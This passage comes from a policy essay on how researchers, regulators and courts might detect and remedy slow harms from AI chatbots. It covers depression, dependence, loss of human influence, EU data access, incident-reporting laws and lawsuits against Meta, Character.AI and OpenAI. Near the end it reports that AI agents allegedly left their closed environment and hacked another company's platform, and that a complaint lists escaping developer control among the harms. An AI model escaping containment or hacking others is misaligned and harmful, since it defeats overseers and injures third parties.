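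Other researchers have used surveys and public records. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, because users have less contact with other people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of active users of the companion service Character.AI, found that the link between use and well-being depended on why and how intensively people used the service, and on how much support they had offline. Many users also described benefits, including less loneliness. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts over time to estimate the effects of AI companions. This method doesn't rely on company logs, but it covers only people who post.

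The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that small samples and a lack of long-term studies limit research on chatbots and mental health. That seems right, and it also applies to the studies that found benefits. Short studies can miss slow harms, just as a four-week trial of cigarettes would have missed lung cancer.

### Comparison with smoking and PFOA

How hard it is to study chatbots depends partly on which harm researchers are looking for. Depression is a useful comparison because it is a serious and plausible harm but has many other causes.

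| Feature | Smoking and lung cancer | PFOA and cancer | Chatbots and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable dose | Cigarettes a day, from patients' memories | Micrograms per litre of blood | Hours, messages and purpose of use, mostly in company logs |
| Comparison group | Light smokers and a few non-smokers | People with much less PFOA in their blood | Non-users, who differ from users and still have ambient exposure |
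| Distinct outcome | A disease rare among non-smokers | Particular cancers, which also have other causes | A common illness with many causes |
| Baseline from before exposure | Death certificates going back decades | No blood samples from before DuPont's emissions | Health surveys from before 2022, which did not ask about AI |

Researchers with access to chatbot records could know more about each person's exposure to AI than any tobacco researcher knew about exposure to smoking. Doll and Hill relied on what patients remembered about decades of smoking, whereas a chatbot company can store the time and text of every message. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a dose, because an hour of homework help and an hour of romantic role-play may have quite different effects.

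There are still many non-users of AI, at least among adults. Parikh and colleagues analyse a 2025 survey of 1,163 Americans, in which 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults who had not finished high school, 73 per cent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a degree. People with more education also tend to be healthier, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could make chatbots look safer than they are. Non-users will become harder to find as companies build AI into phones and search engines.

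The biggest disadvantage for researchers studying AI is probably the kind of harm they would have to measure. Smoking raised the risk of lung cancer so much that ordinary differences between smokers and non-smokers could hardly explain the increase. A small rise in depression among AI users could easily come from ordinary differences between them and non-users. A fixed belief that a chatbot is conscious and in love with the user would be easier to link to AI, though it could be a new form of an illness the person would have developed anyway.

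Researchers could still collect a partial baseline now, before AI use becomes universal. Parikh and colleagues want health surveys to include questions about AI as routinely as questions about diet and exercise. Adding a few questions to an existing survey would cost little, and researchers in 2046 won't be able to collect today's answers.

### Measuring a loss of human influence

Researchers have a questionnaire for depression, but they have no agreed outcome measure for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that people might not detect this loss until they had already given up authority, and that it still needs a clear definition even within military AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence),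 but only as conceptual shorthand. The scale leaves open how influence is spread among people, so it is unclear what the score should be if a thousand executives controlled powerful AI and everyone else had lost their say.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, and each could change for harmless reasons too.

| Candidate measure | Possible sign of lost influence | Harmless explanation |
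|---|---|---|
| Shares of GDP going to labour and to AI | Labour's share falls and AI's rises | People still decide what the AI does |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by people | The share falls | People choose and edit AI-made content they like |
| Complexity of legislation | Legislators cannot understand what they pass | Laws deal with more technical subjects |
| AI's role in courts, agencies and policymaking | Officials follow AI drafts without checking | Officials check the drafts and find them good |

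*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracks signs in real chatbot conversations that individual users have adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their own values. Signs of distorted beliefs rose markedly from June 2025. The trend data cover only conversations that users had rated, so the rise could partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. The trend also does not show whether a court or ministry still controls its own decisions.

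For institutions, a better measure might be how often staff catch the AI's mistakes. An agency could test this by planting a few bad recommendations each month. Counting how often staff overrule the AI would be less informative, because a falling count could mean either that the AI had improved or that staff had stopped checking. If staff caught 80 per cent of the planted errors in 2027 and 30 per cent in 2032, they would have lost much of their practical control, even if the rules still gave them the final decision.

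It also matters whether people could take back decisions they have handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence. An agency could test this by doing some of its work without AI for a week each year. The test would give a warning while there was still time to retrain staff, though researchers would learn little from it about people's influence over the economy as a whole.

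Such tests would give an agency an outcome and something like a dose, which is the share of decisions that AI makes or drafts. Agencies that adopted AI later could serve as a comparison group, unless competition pushed them all to adopt it at the same time. The world economy has no comparison group, and an agency has a baseline only if it runs the tests before it comes to rely on AI.

### Who can see the usage data?

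AI companies control most of the data needed to study their products. Drug makers hold much of the data on theirs too, but governments require them to monitor their drugs after approval and report problems. Parikh and colleagues want similar duties for AI companies, including data-sharing, independent audits and registries of AI exposure. Without such duties, researchers need a company's permission to see its logs, so their interests aren't independent of the company's.

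The European Union has gone furthest towards changing this. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Researchers without commercial interests, including some at non-profit groups, can get data that is already public on the service. To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution, pass a vetting process and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being and to the protection of minors. That would cover Parikh and colleagues' study of depression.

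On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to these rules, classing it as a very large search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, where the threshold is 45 million. OpenAI will have to assess risks to users' mental well-being every year and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that these duties start in January 2027.

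Article 40 may not cover the conversations that matter most, because ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function and a teenager confiding in the chatbot may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think researchers could argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is unsettled. Article 40 does not cover smaller services, although services such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so it must have had fewer than the 45 million EU users required for designation.

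Access has also been slow. The application system for non-public data opened in October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied at once for data from TikTok, waited about 80 working days and learned that it had failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any application. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote the same month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to study Google's AI answers, though they may have meant an application still in progress.

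Even a successful application would supply data only about users, and researchers would still have to link it to those users' health. It may be quicker to recruit volunteers, ask them to donate their chat histories, and follow them alongside non-users. Volunteers are not typical of all users, but the study would not depend on the company's goodwill.

### What incident-reporting laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require developers of the most advanced AI to report certain incidents to the state. Mengesha and colleagues say both laws apply to only a handful of companies and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over AI. The laws would therefore not cover a model that made a million teenagers slightly more depressed, though they would cover one that helped someone build a biological weapon. Neither law requires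 companies to make the reports public.

The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring reports of serious incidents involving AI in high-risk uses and the most capable general-purpose models. But its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and it does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. The Act also requires companies to keep monitoring such systems after release, but does not specify how they should analyse the results.

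A slow harm may not involve any single event that a company could report, so widening the definition of an incident would not be enough. If depression among users rose from 10 to 11 per cent, nobody could say which depressed users would have been well without the chatbot. A law meant to catch this would have to require companies to report rates, much as American factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release every year. Companies could publish, for each model version, the share of users in each age group who show signs of dependence, delusion or suicidal thinking. An outside auditor would have to check the definitions and make sure they stayed the same from year to year.

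## Could courts prove and remedy a slow harm caused by AI?

A court can order a company to change its chatbot and compensate people, whereas publishing rates of dependence or suicidal thinking would not by itself make the company do either. No American court seems to have decided a case about a slow harm from chatbots, but courts have spent several years on the related problems of social media's effects on children and the deaths of people who confided in chatbots.

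### What a claimant has to show

Someone who sues over an injury generally has to show that they were injured, that the defendant caused the injury, and that the defendant broke a duty of care or sold a defective product. The suit is also only worth bringing if the defendant can pay. Each of these conditions tends to be hard to meet when the harm is diffuse.

| What the claimant needs | A death after conversations about suicide | A rise in depression among users from 10 to 11 per cent |
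|---|---|---|
| An injury | A death on a known date | An illness that most of the sufferers would have had anyway |
| A cause | Logs of what the chatbot wrote | Statistics about large groups |
| A duty or defect | A safeguard that failed in a particular conversation | A product that worked as its makers intended |
| A defendant able to pay | Usually one company | Several companies, some of which may have closed |

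The cause is usually the hardest part to prove. Civil courts ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of depression among its users from 10 to 11 per cent. Ten of every eleven depressed users would have been depressed anyway, so each can show only a 9 per cent chance that the chatbot caused their depression. On the statistics alone they would all lose, although the chatbot would have caused 10,000 cases of depression for every million users.

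The chance that a product caused a given person's illness passes 50 per cent only when the product more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied that threshold in 1995, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, to claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Heavy smokers with lung cancer would have met it easily, since a fiftyfold risk implies a 98 per cent chance that smoking caused a given smoker's tumour.

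Evidence about one person can improve these odds. A teenager with no history of depression who fell ill soon after a chatbot update, and whose chat logs include messages discouraging her from seeing friends, has a better case than the average user. California juries also need only find that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even if the harm also had other causes.

State governments can avoid much of the problem by suing under consumer-protection laws, which set a penalty for each violation. California allows up to $2,500, so a million violations could cost a company $2.5 billion, and the state would not have to identify which children became ill.

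### How the social media cases built up

The nearest precedent began in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. In one of them, a 2019 presentation, company researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company, now called Meta, objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

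Two months after the Journal's articles, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation. In 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. They alleged that it had designed its platforms to drive excessive use, misled the public about their safety and illegally collected data on children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

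Families and school districts also sued, and discovery produced documents that Haugen had not copied. A court filing that became public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. One employee worried that withholding the result would make the company look like the tobacco industry. Meta has said the study was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook reported feeling better.

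Independent research on social media was less conclusive than the research on smoking. Facebook reached American colleges gradually between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared students who had it with students who did not yet, and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. But a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing studies did not establish that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

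### The trials of 2026

A Los Angeles jury heard the first test case, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial and both companies have appealed.

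A law called Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The jury also found that both companies knew their platforms could be dangerous to minors and failed to warn of it, according to the Associated Press' *States take Meta to trial in California* (2026).

The states' case reached trial on 18 August. Meta had calculated that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, close to its market value, though law professors told the Associated Press that a court was very unlikely to order an amount near that. Eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech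 Settlement in History* (2026) describes it as the largest state consumer-protection settlement apart from those with tobacco companies. Spread over ten years, even the full amount is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

The required changes to Instagram and Facebook may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. That clause addresses the objection that restricting one company would send teenagers to another. An auditor will assess for five years whether the changes work, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The auditor could learn more if Meta introduced the limits in some states a year before others, because the later states would serve as a comparison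 group.

The states obtained all this without a verdict on whether Meta's platforms make teenagers ill. If they do, waiting for better studies would have exposed more children. If the effect is small, parents and teenagers will have put up with restrictions for little benefit. The PFOA settlement, by contrast, paid scientists to find out what the chemical had done.

Other cases produced less information because the companies settled. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district in May, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. All four also settled, on confidential terms, with two teenagers whose claims were due to be heard together in Los Angeles that autumn. Snap did so on the day of opening statements. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), Sarah Gardner, a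 critic of Snap, said she thought the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. Snap may equally have feared another sympathetic plaintiff and another jury.

Companies can also withhold documents as confidential legal advice. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that this privilege did not protect some communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers on how to handle findings about harm to teenagers. The judge in the states' case also raised concerns about how Meta handled privilege, according to Law360. Tobacco companies had used lawyers in much the same way.

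### Chatbots and users' deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

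That ruling made chatbot cases look more promising than the social media cases had at the same stage. Section 230 is also likely to be a weaker defence for a chatbot company, because its own model produces the replies. But in January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and those cases do not seem to have made public as many internal documents as the cases against Meta did.

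Much of what the public knows comes from the victims' own devices. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents found months of conversations about suicide with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August, quoting the conversations at length and alleging that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and filed the full transcripts under seal.

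One family's logs can't show how often the same thing happens to other users or what the company's staff knew about it. Only the company has that evidence, and a settlement usually ends the search for it.

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight more states sued in October. States have less reason than a grieving family to accept a private settlement, and the Meta case suggests that they can win changes to a product. The addiction allegation is the closest to a slow harm, though the states will find it easier to illustrate with deaths than with years of mild dependence.

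### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In December it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

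A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits for damages against a company. People with injury claims become creditors, who are usually paid after the costs of the bankruptcy and any lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property. If $20 million were left for claims worth $400 million, each person would receive five cents on the dollar. Because the January settlements are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether those families had already received their money. Those families had also sued Google, which later claimants may struggle to hold responsible.

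People whose injuries appear later have the most trouble recovering damages, because bankruptcy courts set a deadline for claims and buyers usually take a company's assets free of its old debts. A teenager who used Character.AI in 2025 and connects an illness with it in 2035 may have no one left to sue.

Asbestos litigation partly solved this problem. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its reorganisation plan created a trust to pay people who fell ill afterwards. The trust soon ran short of money and cut its payments to a fraction of each claim. It could at least identify many of the people asbestos had harmed, because asbestos causes a distinctive cancer. A trust for depression caused by chatbots would have no such distinctive illness to show which people it should pay.

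States can keep enforcing safety laws against a bankrupt company even when private suits have stopped. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a large group of attorneys general told the court that any sale of Character.AI would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects the children's privacy, but a later study or lawsuit would need those records, so an independent party should keep a sealed copy.

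A company that could never pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Even a rich company can have this problem if the possible damage is large enough. In November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If nobody could pay for the harm afterwards, a lawsuit would be useful only if it prevented the harm.

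### Suing to stop the next model

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

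- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Some of the evidence concerns past events. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left the closed environment they were supposed to stay in and hacked another company's platform, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI took days to notice. The rest is mostly warnings from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Tobacco executives denied the danger of their products in public, so their private files were very damaging in court. AI companies have already admitted the danger, so it is easy to prove they knew of it.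 But Amodei's figure is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, and a court cannot test a prediction as it can test evidence of past events.

It can be hard to sue over a danger that everyone shares. The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the health or property of a whole community. In California, a private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if its injury differs in kind from everybody else's, and human extinction would not qualify. The Unfair Competition Law instead requires the claimant to have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI.

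California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The non-profits may therefore be entitled to sue based on an injury that has little to do with the harm they fear. The state's attorney general could bring a similar case without having suffered any loss.

Courts can also act before a harm occurs. Ten Californian cities and counties sued manufacturers of lead paint, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making three of the companies pay to remove the paint from older homes, including homes where no child had yet been poisoned. But the paint was already on the walls, and scientists had spent decades measuring what lead does to children. The court that upheld American limits on lead in petrol in 1976 was reviewing an expert agency's work. A judge in San Francisco would have to estimate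 the risk of an AI catastrophe without comparable measurements or an expert agency's work to review.

A remedy would also be difficult. The judge would have to define what counts as a new model, supervise five large research programmes for years, and consider whether developers elsewhere would carry on. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical about suing before disaster strikes. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside checks that AI agents cannot leave their test environments, seems more likely to succeed because the July incident has already happened and had an identifiable victim.

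Florida has asked for something like this in its own case, in a motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge has not ruled. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The motion may have contributed to that decision, but so may the July hack and the wider alarm that followed.

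Companies that slow down together face a different legal risk. An antitrust suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court order binding all of them might be safer for the companies than an agreement.

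The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to bring to court. Like the catastrophes in the November complaint, it would affect everyone and lie mostly in the future, but there would be no hacked company to call as a witness.

### Arbitration and limits on state law

Many users never reach a court because companies often put arbitration clauses in their terms of service, which send disputes to a private decision-maker without a jury or a public file. In 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration over harm to her son, citing terms he had accepted as a teenager. She also said the company had argued that its liability was limited to $100. The company denied making that argument.

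Arbitration clauses usually ban class actions too, which matters most when a harm is small for each person but affects many. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced such a ban against customers in a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $30, or to prove that a chatbot had made them slightly lonelier. State attorneys general haven't agreed to the companies' terms of service, so these clauses don't stop them from suing.

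Congress could stop these suits, because almost all of them depend on state law. The technology industry has pressed for federal limits on how states regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A federal ban on state laws written specifically for AI might still allow ordinary negligence and consumer-protection claims, depending on its wording. Congress could also strengthen the remedies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Newsday that only Congress could make the protections in the Meta settlement permanent and apply them to every platform.

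### Have courts been faster this time?

The recent cases took much less time from the first clear warning than those over cigarettes and PFOA. Splitting each delay at the date of the lawsuit shows how much of it came before the suit and how much came after.

| Harm | From warning to lawsuit | From lawsuit to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 44 years (1950 to the first state suit, 1994) | 4 years (1998) |
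| PFOA | 17 years (1984 to the class action, 2001) | 4 years (2005) |
| Social media | 4 years (Meta's presentation, 2019, to the states' suit, 2023) | 3 years (2026) |
| Chatbots and suicide | 8 months (the death of Garcia's son to her suit, 2024) | 15 months (January 2026) |

The starting points are not equivalent, because the smoking row begins with a published study, the PFOA and social media rows with internal documents, and the chatbot row with a death. Individual smokers had also been suing since the 1950s, and almost always lost. Still, once a state or a large group of residents sued, the older cases took about four years to settle and the states' case against Meta took about three, so most of the time saved came before these suits were filed.

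Part of that improvement came from Haugen's leak, which put Meta's research in front of prosecutors within two years of the 2019 presentation. The leak was possible because Meta had studied its young users and an employee was willing to copy the results. After watching Meta pay $17 billion, another company's lawyers might well advise it not to study whether its chatbot makes people depressed. The first warning would then have to come from independent researchers, who would need to collect years of data before a state had enough evidence to sue.
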